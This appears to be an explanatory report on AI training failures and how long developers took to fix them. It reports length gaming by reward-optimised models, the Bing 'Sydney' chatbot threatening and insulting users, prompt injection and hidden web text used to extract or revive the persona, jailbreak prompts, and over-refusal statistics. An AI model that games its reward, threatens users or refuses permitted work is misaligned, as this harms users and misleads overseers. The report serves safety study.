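Shen and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by training two reward models together so that their combined score predicted the rater's choice. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The second had 560 million and received text with random noise added, which obscured the meaning but left the length intact. Because the small model could already account for length, training put less pressure on the main model to learn it. The researchers then discarded the small model and used the main one for PPO.

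In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, ordinary PPO made responses 34% longer, while their new method made them 14% longer. Human evaluators gave the new method a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 in another. The researchers warned that their method might not eliminate the length bias.

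### Length gaming without a reward model

Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while β limits how far the model moves from the older model, as in RLHF. By early 2024, nine of the top ten models on a well-known leaderboard for open models had used DPO, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024).

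Park and colleagues found length gaming in DPO too. In Anthropic's public dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 work, the difference was about 8%. Yet after DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average.

The increase was so large because the models were writing answers longer than almost any in the data. A DPO model has an implied reward, β × log(π / π₀), which is the same quantity that RLHF subtracts as a penalty for departing from the older model. This reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on the new model's own answers. A developer that checked only its collected ratings for length bias would have missed most of the problem.

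To correct it, Park and colleagues started from a reward of r − α × length, which is the penalty in the bread example with α in place of λ. They worked out what this does to the DPO formula. For each pair, ordinary DPO minimises −ln(sigmoid(d)), where d is the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The corrected version minimises

−ln(sigmoid(d + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))).

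At the start of training, d is zero because the model hasn't changed yet. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. If raters preferred the longer answer, the sum in the brackets is 1, and the pair affects the model with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(1), or about 0.27. If they preferred the shorter one, the sum is −1 and the strength is about 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives both pairs a strength of 0.5. The correction therefore makes the model learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer won, since a preference for length can't explain the raters' choice.

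The corrected models wrote much shorter answers with no statistically significant change in win rate at the same β. Among models whose answers had the same average length, the corrected ones improved the win rate by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favour long answers, so it probably did not overrate the shorter ones. However, the researchers tested only one model size, 2.8 billion parameters, and only two datasets.

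### Correcting the scoreboard

A leaderboard also rewards padding if its judge prefers long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, in which a model's win rate had a nearly perfect correlation, 0.96, with the average number of distinct tokens in its responses.

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model, called the judge, compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, published in April 2024, introduced a statistical correction to the scores that leaves the judge and the chatbots unchanged. The correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length and other features, then uses that regression to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length.

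A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the chance that the judge prefers the chatbot be

sigmoid(a + b × d),

where d is how much longer the chatbot's answer is, in hundreds of tokens. Suppose the regression finds that a is 0.2 and b is 0.4. If the chatbot's answers are 200 tokens longer than the baseline's, the judge prefers them sigmoid(1.0), or 73%, of the time. Setting d to zero leaves sigmoid(0.2), or 55%. Most of the chatbot's apparent advantage came from writing more.

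The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. But human voters also favor longer answers, so close agreement with their votes doesn't prove that a test is free of length bias.

LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, soon addressed this with a method called style control, described in *Does style matter?* (28 August 2024). Chatbot Arena's ranking assigns each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for the length and formatting of the answers, such as headings and bold text, so that their effect on votes is estimated separately from the chatbots' strengths.

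LMSYS wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. After controlling for style, LMSYS found that the ranking changed and concluded that style strongly affected a chatbot's position.

Similar adjustments later spread to other scoreboards and other features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the Arena method to emoji and emotional tone after newer chatbots had become more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The statistical adjustment is easy to copy, but someone has to identify each new stylistic trick before adding a term for it.

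Length control can also overcorrect. If a chatbot writes more because it has more useful things to say, the regression may treat some of that value as an effect of length. Correcting the scores doesn't shorten the padded answers that users receive. It helps users only indirectly, by giving developers less reason to pad answers for a higher rank.

The first of these corrections came about 26 months after the January start date, or 16 months after the November one. Style control came 944 days after the January date, or 639 days after the November one. Neither correction counts as a stopgap, because no product changed. They don't count as routine testing either, because the leaderboards' operators, rather than the developers, run the tests.

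### Correcting the training

Singhal and colleagues had already tried several changes to training in 2023. Their length penalty replaced the reward R with

R + (1 − length / N) × σ,

where N is a maximum length and σ is the recent spread of the rewards. A response of N tokens gets no bonus, and a very short one gets almost σ. On RLCD this reduced the average output from 94 tokens to 72, but the new model won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward did not rise.

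Rescaling the rewards worked better on WebGPT. It reduced the average output from 230 tokens to 128, and the new model still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the same change lowered the win rate to 46% and 41%. None of the changes worked in all three settings.

Later methods tried to remove the influence of length from the reward model before reinforcement learning began. ODIN (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output to train the chatbot. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares ODIN with a simple length penalty and with the paper's own method, FiMi-RM. The researchers split a test set by whether raters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and measured how often each reward model agreed with the raters.

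| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The uncorrected reward model based on Gemma did worse than chance on test pairs where the shorter answer was better. The longer answer was better in 58% of the pairs, so the model's overall accuracy was still 66.4%, and a standard check would have missed the fault, as with DPO.

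FiMi-RM trains a small extra model to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to avoid following that prediction. In the extra model's predictions, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. This helps explain why a single λ works poorly, since a penalty steep enough to cancel the bias in short answers will penalize long ones too much.

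The better reward model also produced better chatbots. When Zhao and colleagues used it to label the data for DPO, the Qwen model's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a method that does not assume a linear relationship between length and reward. They grouped responses by length and added a penalty when the distribution of rewards differed between groups. If training succeeds, a response's length does not help predict its reward. Models trained this way generally achieved better win rates than models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A stronger correction also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which could become a new bias if taken too far.

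A reward model that ignores length entirely may be the wrong goal. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often value detail and sometimes ask for long answers. Such a model would not reflect those preferences.

### Does length bias persist in 2026?

The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues concludes that length bias persists across training methods. It cites evidence that models trained with DPO still exploit length when training moves them far from their starting point. It also describes how reward models that score each step of a solution give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

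According to the survey, length gaming persists because a reward model has to compress many qualities into one number. Length is easier to represent in that number than conciseness, so a language model trained to score well learns to write longer answers. This is consistent with training records from 2023, in which reward models became confident mainly about pairs where length was enough to predict the preferred answer.

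The evidence is limited because the survey mostly gathers earlier work, and many of the experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Commercial developers generally keep their reward models private, so outsiders can't run the same tests on them. Some evidence suggests that commercial models depended less on length. In early 2024, Park and colleagues noted that the best open models matched strong commercial ones on AlpacaEval's ordinary score but fell well behind once the score accounted for length.

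Even so, the published studies compare training methods rather than follow products over time, so they can't show that a fix lasted. Length gaming is therefore a censored case, meaning its lag has no observed end. As of 1 October 2026, its minimum lags are the same as those for sycophancy (1,708 or 1,403 days).

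## What happened with Bing's Sydney, and how fast was it contained?

Sydney was the internal codename of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Soon after the launch, it insulted users, threatened some of them and told a reporter that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped the length of conversations, which made this behaviour harder to provoke. But a tester in India had complained of the same behaviour 76 days before the launch, and some users could still provoke it a year after the cap.

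### Tests in India

Microsoft had reason to expect trouble from a public chatbot. In 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and took it offline in less than 24 hours because Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that Tay had pushed the company to work out how to avoid similar mistakes (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

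Microsoft began testing Sydney in India in late 2020, within months of OpenAI opening its API. Microsoft later said Sydney was based on "earlier models", without naming them. Few people outside the company knew about the tests until February 2023, when reporters asked about them.

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot called itself perfect and superior and said it did not want feedback. A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

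Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But their date is a good reason to believe them. Gupta posted them a week before ChatGPT came out and more than two months before the public learned of Sydney, so nobody could have copied the style from the news reports of February 2023. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

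### The launch and the cap

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists the main reports of the next ten days. On 10 February, the technology site Ars Technica described how users had extracted Bing's hidden instructions with prompt injection, which means slipping new commands into the text a model reads. On 14 February, the site reported that the chatbot reacted badly when a user showed it that article. Willison wrote about the chatbot's threats on 15 February. On 16 February, the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

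Other users had similar experiences. *AI #1*, a blog's round-up of that week, includes two of the best known. In one, the chatbot gave a user a wrong answer about the release of the second *Avatar* film, then insisted it was still 2022. In the other, Marvin von Hagen, who had published Bing's instructions, asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat.

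Microsoft first explained the behavior a little over a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself or answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The company thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the limits by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

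Bing also began replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Many users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft began to loosen the cap on 21 February, four days after imposing it, and eventually allowed 30 turns per session. The company also kept expanding the product. Five days after the cap, Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported that the chatbot was coming to phones.

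| Date | Event | Days from complaint | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing Sydney in India | – | – |
| 23 November 2022 | Gupta complains on Microsoft's forum | 0 | −76 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | 76 | 0 |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft caps sessions at 5 turns | 86 | 10 |
| 21 February 2023 | Microsoft begins to loosen the cap | 90 | 14 |
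| February 2024 | Users provoke similar behaviour with special prompts | About 15 months | About 12 months |
| 6 August 2024 | Microsoft removes Creative Mode | 622 | 546 |

Microsoft introduced the cap ten days after launch and 86 days after the complaint. Either figure can be called its response time, but the second is fairer to the testers in India, because the count should start when someone first told the company about the problem, even if the message went to the wrong department.

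If RLHF is the relevant training shift, the safety lag from its January 2022 start date is 300 days to the first complaint and 386 days to the cap. Counting from 28 November 2022 instead, the cap came after 81 days, but the complaint came five days before that date. This makes it less natural to treat Sydney as a product of RLHF, but it doesn't rule RLHF out as the cause, because Microsoft may have had models that OpenAI's customers did not.

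### Why the complaint went unheard

Gupta had written to a general support forum, where the person answering apparently knew nothing about the test. They replied, "I’m not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, on the news site Semafor).

The complaint also did not reach the people in charge. On 19 February 2023, two days after the cap, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been no negative feedback of this type. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to the forum thread the next day, 89 days after Gupta posted it. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its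 analysis.

There is no reason to think Parakhin was lying. A team that analyses ratings or a sample of conversations can easily miss a few posts on a forum it doesn't read. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing the posts, but was less forgiving of their surprise, since Tay and other companies' chatbots had already gone wrong in public.

Microsoft's secrecy made the oversight more likely. A support worker who has never heard of a product can't pass a complaint about it to the right team. Researchers and journalists who would have recognised the thread as important in November 2022 had no reason to look for it, because they did not know that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India.

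The thread also weakens Microsoft executives' defence of learning from the public. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made a similar argument to Axios, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They may well be right about laboratories, but Microsoft had already run a test with real users, and at least one of them had found the problem and written it down. Microsoft lacked a way to get the report to someone who could delay the launch.

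### The skipped safety review

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In a submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through them.

In June 2024, the New York Times reported an allegation that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered the report and Microsoft's denial. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4.

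The New Yorker returned to the matter in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a meeting. Microsoft had released an early model there before completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without telling them. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

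The joint safety board should have approved the model before the test began, but didn't. A member of OpenAI's board of directors, which was supposed to oversee the company, learned of this only because an employee mentioned it after a meeting.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. It also reports that Microsoft eventually confirmed using GPT-4 in India, after the New Yorker's article. That order rests on one secondary account and may be a mix-up. Shaw had given his denial to the Times in 2024, so the correction could just as well have followed the Times article. It is certain that the Times published first, that Microsoft denied using GPT-4, and that the New Yorker published almost two years later. Either way, the confirmation came at least 18 months after Gupta's complaint.

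In March 2023, Microsoft said that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, which means since the launch (Fortune, 2023). This affects what Microsoft could have learned from Gupta's complaint. If Gupta was also talking to GPT-4 in November 2022, Microsoft had a complaint about an early version of the model it was about to launch. If the replies came from an older model, they were a warning about a related system. Neither this confirmation nor Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" establishes which model wrote the replies.

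It is less clear whether a review before the India test would have prevented the episode. Microsoft's submission describes extensive testing before the February launch, including several rounds in which experts tried to make the chatbot misbehave and others used it as ordinary customers would. The problem still reached users, so an earlier review might have missed it too. But with a review, more people would have known that a new model was in use, and some of them might have watched for complaints.

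Another dispute over a safety board is sometimes told alongside this one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about it in court in 2026. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety review. Her testimony concerns a separate incident and is not evidence about the tests in India.

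### Long conversations and borrowed tone

Microsoft said Sydney behaved as it did because long conversations confused the model and because it sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations follow from how language models work.

A chatbot continues a text that includes its hidden instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. The instructions make up much of that text at the start of a conversation, but only a small part of it after 15 or 20 exchanges. By then, the model is mainly continuing the pattern of the conversation itself. A single irritable reply makes another one more likely because it becomes part of that pattern.

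The cap could help only if the risk grew during a conversation. If every reply had the same 1% chance of being hostile, someone who used all 50 daily turns would have a 39% chance of getting at least one hostile reply, whether in one conversation of 50 turns or ten conversations of five. If instead the first 14 replies in each conversation were always safe and each later one had a 1% chance of being hostile, a single conversation of 50 turns would carry a 30% risk, and ten conversations of five turns would carry none. By capping conversation length, Microsoft was betting that its product was closer to the second case.

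Conversation length doesn't explain everything. When von Hagen asked the chatbot about himself, it searched the web and read his post about its secret instructions. The Ars Technica article had a similar effect. In both cases, hostile or accusing material entered the conversation from a web page, without a long exchange, so a limit on turns offers little protection against it.

The idea that the chatbot copied its users' tone fits many of the reports, since a lot of those users were trying to provoke it. It also fits what OpenAI had seen in GPT-4 before the final stages of its training. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, said in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), an Atlantic article, that the early model "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". If a user was thinking about self-harm, the model could encourage them.

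But Sydney did not always stay polite with polite users, as it should have if it were only mirroring them. The *Avatar* argument started with the chatbot's own mistake. Sydney may have been imitating the many online arguments in its training data, in which a correction often draws an angry reply, and treating the user as an opponent. This is a guess, but it would explain why a correction alone could start an argument.

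### Did Sydney have RLHF?

Sources conflict on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had trained Sydney with RLHF before the launch.

The main evidence that Microsoft's version of GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback comes from a late-2023 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, based largely on interviews at Microsoft. It describes how hundreds of workers questioned the model and chose between pairs of responses, hundreds of thousands of times in all, a method the article calls reinforcement learning with human feedback. It also describes earlier tests by Microsoft's experts, one of whom had got the model to play a sexual predator in a conversation with a child.

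However, the Wall Street Journal reportedly found that Microsoft released Sydney without such safety training. The chatbot's behaviour also suggests this. It called users irrelevant and doomed, which few raters would prefer, and fought with them over the date, which seems unlikely for a model that has learned to please its users.

Microsoft's list of safeguards for Bing Chat, in its 2023 submission to the UK government, gives weaker support to this view. The list includes gradual release, links to sources, content filters, written instructions to the model and limits on the number of turns, but not RLHF. However, it covers only some of Microsoft's measures, and OpenAI would have done much of the work on the model itself.

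At least two explanations would reconcile the accounts. Microsoft's sources may have described training done after the launch, when later versions of Bing did become much calmer. Or Sydney may have had some RLHF that covered the wrong things. Duhigg's examples concern dangerous or sexual requests, and raters who compare single responses to such requests teach the model very little about how to behave in the twentieth turn of an argument about itself. InstructGPT's training episodes, for instance, ended after one response.

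The evidence makes it more likely that Sydney had too little RLHF, or RLHF aimed at other problems, than that a thorough attempt failed. It can't rule out that Sydney had no RLHF at all.

If Sydney had no RLHF, its hostility would belong with the failures of base models, not with problems that RLHF partly causes, such as sycophancy. The case would also show a developer leaving out a safety method that was already available. OpenAI had announced InstructGPT 376 days before Bing's launch, and ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, had been public for 69 days. The lag would then be the time one company took to apply a known remedy.

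If Sydney did have RLHF, its behaviour suggests that human ratings can make a model's answers more polite in the situations raters see, while leaving its behaviour in long or unusual conversations close to that of a base model.

### Was haste to blame?

Haste may explain why Microsoft launched a hostile model, but it can't explain the hostility itself, so it isn't an alternative to these explanations. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly with an unreleased version of GPT-4, since it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange responses. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) carries a news agency's summary of that report.

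According to the same summary, some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others argued that Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. The companies had barely ten weeks to learn from that use, and they did not fix the fault Gupta had described in that time.

Launching a model before everything is fixed can be reasonable, especially when the remaining failures are ones nobody has seen yet. The Decoder, in an article critical of the launch, also considered the view that large AI models can benefit society only if companies develop them together with the public. Microsoft's preview was limited, and the company found a problem and responded within days. But Microsoft already had reports from its earlier tests. Delaying the launch by a few weeks in February 2023 would have given it time to review them, a far smaller burden than a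 second test on the public.

### Was the cap a repair?

The cap on conversation length was a stopgap. It limited the long conversations in which the model tended to go wrong, but it did not change the model. It could help only while it was in place, and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 turns, twice the length at which it had said that trouble began. In the invented example above, where each reply after the fourteenth has a 1% chance of being hostile, a 30-turn conversation carries a 15% risk. Yet the scenes of February 2023 did not return on the same scale as the limit rose, so something besides the limit must have been holding the behaviour back. Microsoft had changed the chatbot's instructions, telling it to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss its own existence, and it may also have changed the model.

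Users found ways around these measures. One website brought the persona back by hiding instructions in text that Bing could read but visitors could not see. In February 2024, a year after the cap, people circulated prompts that made the chatbot, by then called Copilot, threaten users and encourage suicide. Some of them said that Sydney had returned. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such responses in normal use. A chatbot that threatens people only after an elaborate prompt is a much smaller problem than one that does so when someone corrects a date, but the prompts showed that the chatbot could still behave this way.

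Shortly after the launch, Microsoft said it was considering a switch between more precise and more creative answers. The creative setting became Creative Mode, which reportedly kept giving users access to the model behind Sydney. Microsoft removed Creative Mode on 6 August 2024, 536 days after the cap, closing the last known route to the persona in its own product. Microsoft did this by withdrawing a model, so the removal doesn't show that anyone had found a way to correct it.

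Microsoft never published a rate of hostile replies for Bing, so it is hard to establish whether later chatbots have a lasting repair. The company reported the share of answers that users liked and the share of conversations that ran long. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot threatened or insulted someone, and ratings could be mostly positive even if a few conversations went very badly. Without a starting rate, no later test can show how far the rate fell. The first report about Sydney and the stopgap have exact dates, but there is no date for a first measurement or a lasting repair.

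The persona has also outlived the product. On 2 August 2024, four days before Creative Mode disappeared, a Twitter user showed that the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, could imitate Sydney in a rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had no part in building Bing's chatbot, so the model probably learned the persona from the web, which by then contained many of Sydney's conversations and much writing about them. Thezvi considers this a permanent consequence of the India tests, because they helped put the idea of Sydney into later models' training data.

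A single imitation of Sydney by a base model is limited evidence of danger, because base models can continue text in the style of almost any well-known character, including a villain from a novel. The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot makes such a character much less likely to appear unprompted. But Microsoft's limit on conversation length could not remove the conversations people had already published, so a developer training on recent web text now has to deal with a persona that another company's chatbot created.

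## Which other failures came with instruction-following models, and how long did they last?

Sycophancy and Sydney made headlines, and publicity may have hastened the response to them, so a baseline built only from famous cases could mislead. Four less publicized failures also came with instruction-following models: they refused harmless requests, expressed confidence that didn't match their accuracy, followed instructions planted in outside text, and let users get around their safety training. Developers have made needless refusals much rarer in everyday use, though not in biology or cybersecurity. The other three failures were still open in 2026.

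### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means declining a safe request because it resembles a dangerous one. It comes from training models to be harmless, which rewards them for refusing dangerous requests. Suppose 95 of every 100 training prompts containing the word "kill" are harmful. A model that refuses every prompt with that word will be right on 95% of them. But programmers often ask how to kill a process, meaning to stop a running program, so the same rule could be wrong most of the time in a product.

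OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that RLHF could make a model refuse harmless requests or hedge too much, and that vague instructions to raters were one possible cause. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

To fix this, OpenAI added an extra reward from a classifier that checked each response against written rules. It sorted responses into types such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content and a safe answer. Training could then reward refusals of harmful prompts and answers to prompts known to be safe.

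The first test built for over-refusal, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), came out in August 2023, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). *XSTest* has 250 safe questions that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, with 25 questions of each of ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly changing the safe ones, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

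Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering, such as objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. The results are from the revised paper.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
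| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game, while GPT-4 fully refused 52% of questions about fictional characters' private details but few others.

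Röttger and colleagues blamed *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. They could not confirm this for Llama 2 because Meta had not published its training data. The Llama 2 model was ten times as large as the Mistral one but refused far more safe questions, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

Meta dropped Llama 2's original system prompt after criticism in an earlier version of the paper and elsewhere. The change was a stopgap, and without the prompt the model still fully refused 60% of the questions that used violent words in a safe setting.

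Röttger and colleagues pointed out that over-refusal makes a model less useful but doesn't obviously cause harm, so a developer could reasonably tolerate some of it in exchange for much better behaviour on dangerous requests.

The next year, Anthropic reported a large improvement. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, added to the *Claude 3 Model Card* on 20 June 2024, gives the share of harmless prompts that each model wrongly refused. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

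| Model | XSTest | Harmless WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 6.6% |

The models rank in nearly the opposite order on the two tests. Judged by XSTest alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to have almost stopped refusing safe requests, but it still refused about one in nine harmless prompts from real users. Röttger and colleagues had warned that a good score on their short English questions would not show that a model behaves well in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 96.4% of WildChat's toxic prompts, compared with 92.0% for Claude 3 Opus, so it was not simply more permissive.

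Anthropic continued to test for over-refusal. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports refusals of benign requests, even though the model was a minor update. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives refusal rates on such requests of 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.23% (about one in 435) for Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

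*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six models from three developers on the older public over-refusal tests in August 2026 and found the tests close to saturated, with little left to measure.

### Refusals in biology and cybersecurity

Results are much worse in newer tests in specialised fields. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task but name different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under strict legal control. In May 2026, the researchers ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models.

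Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Caution about toxins and germs alone can't explain the highest rate, because a third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins. Even if the strictest model answered only prompts from that third, it must have refused at least 84% of them.

The overall refusal rate says little about a model's judgment, because it mixes good refusals with bad ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, which for refusals is

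J = share of risky prompts refused − share of safe prompts refused.

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at spotting the riskiest prompts. This suggests it had become stricter but no better at judging which prompts to refuse.

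*BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 protein sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences, which gives a J of 0.53. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, for a J of only 0.20. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequence in either group.

RLHF may not be the main cause of these refusals. Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse than other developers' models, and 99.8% of their outright refusals fell under the same safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues think the refusals come more from how Anthropic provides access to its models than from the models themselves. If so, retraining the models might leave many of the refusals in place.

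Some of the strictness is deliberate, and it is hard to tell how much is a mistake. Developers have added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity because a wrong answer could do serious harm. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether such filters keep attackers from getting meaningful help or mainly hinder research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

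Over-refusal has therefore become less common, but it hasn't been fixed. Anthropic's rates stayed low through several releases, but those figures come from its own tests. A scientist using a frontier model in 2026 could still have legitimate requests refused every day.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on half the days, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

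*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's confidence with their accuracy on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. When GPT-4's confidence was about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

To measure calibration error, researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 5 points.

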